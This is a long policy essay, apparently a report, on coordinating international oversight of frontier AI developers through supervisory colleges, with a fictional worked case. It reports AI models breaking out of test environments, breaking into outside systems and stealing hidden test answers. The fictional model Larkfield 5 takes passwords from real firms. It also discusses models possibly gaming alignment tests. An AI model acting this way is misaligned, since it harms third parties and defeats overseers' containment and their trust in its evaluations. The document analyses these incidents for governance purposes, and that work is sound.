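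Suppose a developer learns on a Monday that thieves have copied its model and used it to injure people. The Code of Practice gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so it should tell the AI Office by Saturday. It has until Thursday to tell New York and 15 days to tell California, though California's deadline is shorter if more people are in imminent danger. None of the three has to share the report with the others.

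### Testing models together

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. CSIS sees this as part of a wider decline in official use of the word, even though the laws are still largely about safety.

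The network's members have run joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. This pilot was meant to work out how institutes could test the same model together.

Nine members took part in the second exercise, but the United States did not. They tested two models in ten languages, including French and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about harms such as crime and breaches of privacy. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated graders, which the testers compared with human reviewers, both varied with the language and the type of harm. A third exercise covered AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The main purpose of this exercise was to improve the testing methods rather than judge the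 models. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

Common methods are useful for the same reason as a common capital standard. If two authorities get different results for the same model, they need to know whether the difference comes from the model or the test. But anyone could download the models used in the first two exercises, so those exercises did little to show whether members could trust each other with a company's secrets.

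In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model tested. This resembled a supervisory college's joint inspection, but unlike most insurance supervisors, neither institute could require the tests or order the developer to change anything afterwards.

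The newest agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts could serve one function of a supervisory college, but the text sets no deadlines for them.

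### When AI agents left their test environments

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how this arrangement works. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The models did this to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking, according to The Next Web. Anthropic also reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

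On 31 July an official told reporters that the companies had informed the Commission of both incidents before the news became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The companies had good reason to be open, since the Commission's enforcement powers were about to take effect and both were already dealing with its officials.

It is less clear which American authorities knew, or when. SB 53 may not have required a report to California. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Breaking into a company's computers to cheat on a test might meet neither definition.

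Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives called for faster testing. A supervisor that regularly questioned employees might have heard these concerns in time. The AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but it works only if employees come forward.

By early September, the Commission had sent selected developers its first known requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, would not name the recipients. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control. Virkkunen told the panel that the questions included whether developers run their models in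 environments the models cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

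In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had entered any organisation based in the EU. So months later, a host authority with the power to demand a model's weights was still relying on the developers to find out whether the incidents had affected its own territory.

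The early warnings worked better than the follow-up. AIG's lead supervisor also received an important warning, and the problem was what happened afterward. But the two incidents reveal little about how often companies report such problems, because incidents that developers kept secret would not be on the record.

### Does the AI Act reach into the laboratory?

Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that they fall outside the AI Act. The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market, as well as models whose sole purpose is scientific research. These exceptions make sense because the act reaches beyond Europe. Without them, a university group in the United States might have to follow much the same rules as Google. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the same concern about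 researchers whose work falls outside the exceptions.

The lawyers' argument looks weaker for Sol than for an unreleased model. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, only the second of the two OpenAI models was unreleased. An exception for testing before release is hard to apply to a model that customers already use, and a company cannot easily claim that a model it sells exists solely for science.

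The Commission may also be able to act on unreleased models. People familiar with its inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, a company that supplies advanced models in the EU must consider dangers that arise while it develops those models. The testing exception also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Neither company planned such a test, but their models reached other organisations' live systems. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* finds a similarly blurred line between laboratory and real-world use in medical AI.

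No court has settled the matter. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Commission could examine a model closely once it was on sale but would have little authority over earlier experiments. Insurance supervisors don't have this problem because an insurer's risks begin when it sells a policy, whereas a frontier developer can cause harm before it has sold anything.

### What limits sharing between governments

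The most natural lead supervisor lacks compulsory powers because of American politics. Bloomberg reported that in November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He still opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress is deadlocked, according to Duball. After signing the accord with the six companies, Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Bank supervisors do similar work when they examine the complicated trading books of large banks, though they took decades to build the expertise.

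Security rules also make it harder to share information across borders. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so American officials might be unable to tell a foreign supervisor exactly how a model performed on them. Developers that give the government early access also get confidentiality and nondisclosure protections, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Companies may need these protections before they will hand over an unreleased model, but they could also stop an agency from sharing what it learned.

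The US government can also block access directly. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe. Then on 12 June, CSIS reports, a US export control directive barred non-US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. While such an order is in force, the developer can't let a European examiner test the model, even if the EU has a legal right to demand it.

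Europe and California restrict sharing too. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that protects it adequately. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign authorities. AI authorities have no equivalent of the IAIS memorandum under which insurance supervisors exchange confidential information. The Commission may soon know a great deal about how OpenAI and Anthropic contain their models, and CAISI may have its own test results for the same models, but each would need separate legal permission to share its information with the other.

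## Proposals for coordinated oversight of AI developers

Officials, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to coordinate oversight of AI developers. Few of these proposals mention supervisory colleges, and most borrow from other fields, such as aviation, stockbroking and internet security.

### Colleges for competition cases

Olivier Guersent, then the European Commission's top competition official, made the proposal closest to a college at a conference in Washington on 1 April 2025. Hirst (2025), in *EU’s Guersent says 'colleges' of antitrust enforcers would focus global enforcement*, reports that Guersent wanted competition authorities to learn from the colleges that oversee cross-border banks. He had run the Commission's financial regulation department from 2014 to 2019. He said a college could avoid "30 cases around the world that are, in a sense, the same". He thought AI especially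 suitable because authorities from Washington to Tokyo had already been studying the industry. Benoît Coeuré, the head of France's competition authority and a former European Central Bank official, had proposed the same idea.

Suppose 30 authorities suspect that a developer's exclusive deal with a cloud company harms competition. Today each would have to collect the same contracts and question the same managers. In a college, one authority could do this and share the evidence with the rest.

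Guersent himself raised the main objection, that combining many countries' concerns into one case creates problems of sovereignty. He expected these problems to make the idea unpopular. An insurance college does not combine cases in this way, because each supervisor keeps its own decisions. Competition authorities could likewise share evidence and still decide separately, though the company would then face 30 decisions.

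The bigger limitation is that competition authorities look for abuses of market power, so a developer with few customers could build a dangerous model without giving them any reason to investigate. They also work through cases that eventually end, rather than monitoring a company continuously as a supervisor does.

### Supervisors who learn from each other

Borgogno and Perrazzelli argue that no authority can master AI alone. If a bank uses AI to sell loans based on data from customers' household devices, the product may concern the financial supervisor, the data protection authority, the competition authority and the telecommunications regulator. They want these authorities to start by pooling their expertise within each country, as four British regulators do in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Authorities in like-minded places, such as Britain and the EU, could then exchange methods.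 The British forum began something similar in June 2023, when it launched a network with its Australian, Dutch and Irish counterparts.

This approach could improve what each authority knows without giving any of them access to a developer's head office. Most of the authorities involved are also responsible for markets or personal data, not for whether a developer can contain its models. Borgogno and Perrazzelli respond that a major agreement between the world's main blocs is unlikely soon, and that without shared expertise some countries may rely too heavily on developers to police themselves. That is a good reason to start with this approach. AIG's lead supervisor had access to the company but too little expertise to understand what it found.

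The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, would go further and create a permanent global institution. Its *Supervisory Perspective on Global AI Governance*, written alongside the interim report of the UN's AI advisory body, proposes that the institution monitor risks, set standards, exchange knowledge and organise peer reviews. The authority draws on its experience as the coordinator of AI supervision in the Netherlands since 2023.

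This institution would resemble the IAIS more than a college, since it would bring supervisors together without overseeing any particular company. Its peer reviews could be too polite, like those in banking and insurance. It would also depend on members that may have few resources. The Dutch authority's coordination department, for example, started with €1 million in 2023 and planned to reach €3.6 million by 2026. But small authorities would probably gain the most from sharing the work.

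### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and 11 co-authors, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of AI met international standards. It would check each country's oversight much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee aviation. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

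If a country lost its certificate for letting its developers skip safety tests, its chatbots could no longer be sold in certified countries, and neither could a medical device that relied on one of its models. The government would still have sole power over its developers, but if it failed to use that power, the country's exporters would lose money.

The Basel Committee's 1992 standards rely on similar pressure. The people who judge a foreign regime can get it wrong, as France did when it approved AIG's lead supervisor.

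The United States is an even harder case because its federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements, so it might not qualify for a certificate. Other countries would then have to ban products that their own citizens and companies use every day, and American officials would know they were reluctant to do so. Trager and colleagues expect certification to become more useful as governments agree on the risks and on minimum standards, but the trade bans were supposed to help bring about that agreement. The threat to withhold chips would also be much weaker without the United States, because American companies design most of the advanced ones.

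### A new international institution

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway, joined by leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

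The leaders did not specify whether this institution could inspect a developer or give it orders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had earlier described one possible version, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance through audits or licences. The paper's precedents include the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

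The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. An institution without the United States could not inspect the leading American developers at home, and one without China would not cover their main foreign rivals. Ho and colleagues accept that monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, but argue that the major powers may share an interest in safety and that an agreement covering smaller rivalries may be feasible.

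Another objection is that exploring an institution commits nobody to anything. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but wanted "practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). One fairly practical idea in the call is that governments could start sharing incident reports without waiting for a new institution, provided they changed the secrecy rules that prevent it.

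### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a global AI deal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Burnham calls on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

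The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a group of like-minded countries. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken a compact. The Trump administration's opposition to robust regulation makes a strong one unlikely.

The G20's 2008 call for supervisory colleges was not binding, but it set a deadline of four and a half months. A non-binding compact on AI could similarly ask for a college for each leading developer by a certain date. However, the G20 leaders in 2008 could assign the work to supervisors that already had legal powers over banks and insurers. Many G20 countries, including Britain, have no supervisor with such powers over AI.

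### A standards authority run by the industry

The leading AI companies have proposed copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an American organisation that oversees stockbrokers. The stockbrokers pay for it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July 2026 under which companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, but later required for release in the United States. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also published plans that summer. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, according to Constantin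 (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that a body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first sought federal oversight for the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. By late September, they were planning to go ahead anyway and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

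An industry body could recruit experts quickly and would not need an act of Congress. But the companies had not explained how it would enforce its standards, and without federal oversight it would lack an important part of the FINRA model. If a developer refused to delay a release, the body might be able to do little more than criticise it.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy discuss the earlier version, with government oversight, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before 2008. They also expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body that the industry pays for. Foreign spies would also have a strong interest in the body, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer.

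Nguyen and colleagues propose that only money from outside the industry pay for defining what counts as safe, while companies could fund shared testing tools. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would not guarantee evaluators access to the models. Nguyen and colleagues note that each company now grants access at its own discretion, one release at a time. The industry body needs only the American developers to join, so it could start without China, but Chinese developers would be free to ignore it.

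### A network of independent testers

Konstantinos Komaitis doubts that AI needs a new global overseer. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), he argues that governments should build expertise in many places and connect it, as computer security teams did. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the first response was uncoordinated. Countries and companies then set up their own response teams. In 1990 they created a forum for the teams to share information and work together, but it did not take charge of them.

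Komaitis wants a network of AI testing institutes with common methods and secure ways to share sensitive findings. Each institute would have to show that it could handle advanced models safely before getting controlled access to them. A tester in Nairobi might find a problem with a local language that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss. The joint tests in ten languages found differences of this kind.

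The internet comparison has a serious weakness, which Komaitis partly acknowledges, because a few companies control the most advanced AI. A security team could examine the worm on its own computers, but a testing institute cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. Komaitis supports mandatory testing before release, so his network would still need governments with the power to require it. Britain and the EU could connect their testers without American or Chinese help, but only the EU could currently compel a developer to provide access.

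### Early warning across several companies

All these arrangements, as well as a college that oversees only one developer, could miss a danger that appears at several developers at once. For example, if a tester finds a way around one model's safeguards and a similar method works on two other companies' models, each developer may treat it as a small problem with its own model.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early warning system for dangerous AI capabilities and security breaches, based on the rules that financial authorities introduced after 2008 to protect the whole financial system and not just individual banks. It would cover the models that developers use internally. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report to a national coordinator, who would look for patterns across companies and alert a team of specialists with a plan already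 in place. In the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive the reports and that CAISI assess them. The EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute could do the same in their jurisdictions, using a common reporting format.

Each model would also have to meet safety requirements that increase with its possible impact. Mehta estimates this impact by multiplying the computing power used to train the model by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely connected model in the industry. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. If the developer then connected the model to more of its own systems and the model's reach rose to 0.9, the score would rise to 72, and the developer would have to isolate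 the model more strictly or test it more.

The system would also count hours of safety testing and give less credit to testers who had little access to the model. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent team count as 1,000 if the team can examine the model's internal workings, but as 200 if it can only send the model questions.

These numbers could give supervisors false confidence. A bank's capital ratio at least starts from audited accounts, whereas estimates of autonomy and reach are rough, and developers have reason to understate them. Mehta discusses this objection at length and wants to test the measures in a pilot rather than treat them as finished tools. To limit gaming, each developer would publish its own score next to one calculated by a standard method. Bank rules have a similar safeguard, under which a bank's own model cannot reduce its risk-weighted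 assets, which determine how much capital it needs, below 72.5 per cent of the standard figure.

Mehta also warns that a government could misuse the reports to spy on developers or punish those it disliked. Legal limits on how the reports are used could reduce this danger, as could leaving out model weights and user data. The pilot would be voluntary, and the American agencies would need new legal powers to make reporting compulsory. Mehta thinks agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction, possibly but not necessarily China, would do much to stop developers from moving to places with weaker rules.

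### Public and private supervisors

The proposals differ sharply in who could make a developer change what it does.

| Proposal | Who could give a developer orders | Role of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Guersent's competition colleges | Each competition authority, under its own law | Could start without either, but the home authority would normally chair |
| Borgogno and Perrazzelli's coordination | Each national authority | Neither needed |
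| Dutch proposal for a global institution | Each national supervisor | Neither needed to start |
| Certification of countries | Each national government | United States needed in practice; China needed to cover its developers |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Not settled | Both needed for worldwide verification |
| Manchester Compact | Each national government | Both needed, as G20 members |
| Industry Standards Authority | Not settled | American companies needed, but neither government |
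| Komaitis's network | Governments that require testing | Neither needed to start |
| Mehta's early warning system | National authorities, if new laws allow it | United States needed for the American pilot; China not needed |

Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School has studied which supervisory jobs suit public authorities and which they can delegate. The Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the study, which compares Swiss supervision of money laundering, American securities regulation, Indian self-regulation of securities markets, EU data protection, and EU product checks. Frimpong finds that delegation works for limited technical tasks, while jobs that require coercion and public accountability need direct public involvement. A hybrid is useful where a job needs both technical expertise and legal authority. Public authorities must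 also supervise any body to which they delegate.

The study compares a few cases and does not measure how well each system prevents harm. Still, its conclusions suggest that an industry body could develop tests and certify auditors, but a public authority should decide whether to stop a release.

Under that arrangement, the EU would need to know whether American officials were supervising the industry body properly before relying on its tests. The AI Office could repeat the most important tests itself, but only if it had the staff and the developer gave it access to the same model.

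## Testing a college for one AI developer, function by function

The AI developer in this exercise, Larkfield, and its troubles are fictional, but the laws and agencies are those of December 2026.

Larkfield's parent company in San Francisco trains and owns the models. An Irish subsidiary signs the contracts with European customers, and a subsidiary in Singapore sells to customers in Asia. A third subsidiary runs a laboratory in London, where 150 researchers build safety tests. Larkfield rents data centres in the United States, Canada and Japan. People in Brazil use its models, but it has no company there.

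Larkfield 4 is on sale worldwide. Larkfield 5 is stronger, but only staff in San Francisco and London can use it. They use it mainly to write software and produce training data. At least one real developer, Anthropic, works this way. In August, it revealed that it had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5. Its staff "heavily used" the stronger one, Model 2, for much the same tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

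A college for Larkfield would have eight functions. It could start most of them now with the company's cooperation, but could perform few without it.

| Job | Under present law | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a lead | Possible by agreement | American powers to compel the company |
| Membership | Possible | A test that fits AI better than the size of a local company |
| Secrecy checks | The EU can sign agreements; California's law does not mention foreign authorities | A shared memorandum and new law in California |
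| Shared risk assessment | Possible with Larkfield's consent | A legal right to the evidence in San Francisco |
| Common measure | No counterpart | An agreed way to measure the risk |
| Joint inspection | Possible with Larkfield's consent | A right to enter the head office |
| Corrective action | The EU can act in its own market | Power over models that only staff use |
| Crisis planning | Contact lists and drills are possible | Power to shut a model down; no counterpart to winding up an insurer |

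### Choosing a lead, members and secrecy rules

The lead supervisor should be American under the tests insurance supervisors use. Larkfield's head company, senior managers and main risks are all in San Francisco. The United States also has most of the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022.

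But no American authority has everything a lead needs. CAISI has the expertise but cannot compel anyone, and California cannot test a model. The EU's AI Office can do more than either, but only as a host. A workable compromise would be for CAISI to lead, with the AI Office as its deputy. The authorities could agree to this among themselves, since it would not change anyone's legal powers. CAISI would depend on Larkfield's goodwill until Congress gave it the power to compel cooperation.

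The insurance test for membership, based largely on the size and riskiness of the local company, would work badly here. The Irish subsidiary books all of Larkfield's European revenue, yet the London laboratory matters more because its staff use Larkfield 5. Canada and Japan might not qualify, because the data centres there belong to other companies. It would be better to base membership on where the models run, where staff can use unreleased ones and where many people depend on them.

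On that test, the members would come from the United States, the EU, Britain, Singapore, Canada and Japan. All six belong to the international network of AI testing institutes, which met in Seoul in July, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The members would therefore already know one another, whereas Gibraltar's regulator was a stranger to New Zealand's when it asked about CBL.

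Secrecy is harder, because there is no memorandum that all six could sign. Until there is one, Larkfield could sign a waiver allowing the members to discuss its documents, as companies often do when several competition authorities review the same merger. But Larkfield would choose which documents the waiver covered and could withdraw it when the news was bad. A memorandum would be much safer. It would also take little work to maintain, because almost the same authorities would sit in every developer's college and could rely on one check of each other's laws.

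### A shared assessment without a capital ratio

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has tried something like a shared risk assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. A college could start with a similar assessment at Larkfield, dividing the subjects among its members. It would need Larkfield's consent, just as METR needed the consent of those four companies.

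The members would then need a way to decide whether Larkfield was safe enough. Insurance supervisors can at least check whether a group's capital is above 100 per cent of the requirement. An AI developer instead describes its risk in words, based on its own judgement. For example, Anthropic raised its rating of one kind of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

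In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR how far a supervisor can rely on such a rating. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

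The reasons for a rating matter more to a supervisor than the rating itself. Reassurance based on what a model cannot yet do no longer holds when a better model arrives. A college that had recorded only the word "low" would have missed that the rating depended on the model's limitations.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. The company redacted nothing, and METR changed only some wording and details of its method.

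More access did not settle how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For a separate review, METR saw the private report and much other unpublished data on the question. Anthropic watches for a doubling in the pace of progress compared with before AI helped, and did not think this had happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even the people at METR and Anthropic who had seen this evidence were unsure what much of it meant.

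Outside review can still improve a company's work. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI has no equivalent of an insurer's capital ratio. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks companies' claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra wants much more evidence published first, so that outside scientists can form their own opinions and judge the evaluators too.

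This recommendation is awkward for a college, which exists to exchange confidential information, but a college can still follow it if members publish whatever would not help a thief or a rival. They could begin with simple measures that mean the same thing at every developer, such as how long an incident goes unnoticed. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Members would also need to report how much each developer searched, because a company that reads fewer of its logs will find fewer incidents.

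### Inspections, orders and crisis plans

The American and British institutes still test models together. In July they examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the leading American models. But Kimi K3 was already on the market. To inspect Larkfield properly, a team would need to use Larkfield 5, read the logs and question staff.

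Anthropic has promised outside evaluators such as METR this kind of access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "employee-like" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The last objection is the most serious, and better staffing would not fix it. If the evaluators also reported to a college, Larkfield could still remove them unless a law prevented it, but it would have to explain itself to six governments.

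Inspecting an AI model can also cause harm, which reading an insurer's books rarely does. On 4 August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The model was Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. A college would need rules for containing the models it tests, and its members would have to report their own accidents to each other as promptly as they expected Larkfield to report its own.

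Suppose the inspectors found that Larkfield could not contain Larkfield 5. The AI Office could fine the company or restrict Larkfield 4 in the EU, but its authority over a model that only staff use is in dispute. If Larkfield had broken California law, the state could fine it up to $1 million per violation. With revenue of $20 billion a year, Larkfield would take in $1 million every 26 minutes, while the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. The British institute and CAISI could only ask Larkfield to fix the problem.

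A new federal law might not help. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and one critic, Nathan Calvin, thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. If a college's lead had federal powers it could almost never use, the college would be little better off than one led by CAISI today.

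Crisis planning is easier to start. The members could agree who phones whom in an emergency at any hour, draft public statements, and practise with Larkfield once or twice a year. They could also list a contact at each data centre who can cut a model off from the internet.

An insurer's resolution plan is meant to get policyholders paid after the company fails. There is no equivalent for a developer. If Larkfield went bankrupt, its model weights might be its most valuable asset, and a court trying to repay creditors would have reason to sell them to the highest bidder. Someone would need the power to check whether that buyer could keep the weights secure.

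### One incident, from the first hour to day 30

Larkfield's incident follows a real pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a batch that the search missed and that staff came across while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

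At nine on a Monday morning in London, a Larkfield researcher reads the log of a weekend cybersecurity test. Larkfield 5 was running in the Canadian data centre with an unintended internet connection. It treated real companies as practice targets and took passwords from a payments firm in Brazil and a hospital software supplier in Portugal. The researcher stops the test and phones San Francisco, where it is one in the morning.

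The table's right-hand column assumes that the college's members have secrecy agreements and that Larkfield has promised to call the lead within a day.

| Time | Who knows without a college | Who knows with a college |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | A few Larkfield employees | The same employees |
| Day 1 | Larkfield's managers and lawyers | Also CAISI, which alerts the other members |
| Day 3 | Also the two victims, and any authority Larkfield chooses to tell | Also the Brazilian and Portuguese cybersecurity agencies |
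| Day 5 | Also the AI Office, if the reporting rules cover the test | All members have the same written account |
| Day 15 | California, but only if someone has died or been injured | All members know of a third victim, in Chile |
| Day 30 | The AI Office is waiting for documents, and other authorities know what Larkfield or the press has told them | Members have discussed the logs and agreed what to ask of Larkfield |

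The college makes no difference in the first hour, when stopping the model matters most, but it starts to help later that day. Because the Canadian member has heard about the incident through the college, it can ask the data centre's owner to keep records that the owner would otherwise delete. The Japanese member asks whether the same test ran in Japan. It did, and Larkfield finds that the model also entered a university's network in Chile. If another company built the test, members who sit in other developers' colleges will want to warn that company's other customers, so the secrecy agreement should allow such warnings.

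By day 30, the members also need to judge why it happened, and the company's first explanation may change. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic described its incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Its statement of 31 August also blamed the models, for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. Correcting the settings would be enough if Larkfield's connection was the whole problem, but if the model would attack real targets whenever it had the chance, the members should worry about every other place where staff use it.

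The scenario favors the college because it assumes that Larkfield reports quickly and that the members share everything with each other. Without either of these, the table's two columns would look much the same. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission of their real incidents before the news became public, without any college. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the secrecy agreements and a list of phone numbers, which governments could have without the rest of the college.

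### Harm in a country outside the college

An insurer normally harms people in countries where it has sold policies. But Larkfield 5 harmed a university in Chile, where the developer might have had no customers, so nobody could have predicted that Chile should be a member of the college.

Inviting every country would make the college too large and too likely to leak confidential information. It would be reasonable instead for every government to name an agency that the college can call, and for members to promise to warn any country whose people or companies are in danger. Chile would learn what happened to the university without seeing how Larkfield trains its models. It would still have no say in what Larkfield did next, much like a host country whose supervisor fails an insurance college's secrecy check.

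### Weights that nobody can recall

No government can ring-fence a model whose weights are public the way Hong Kong could ring-fence the money in its local BCCI bank. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone can copy such a model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and that its developer cannot withdraw it.

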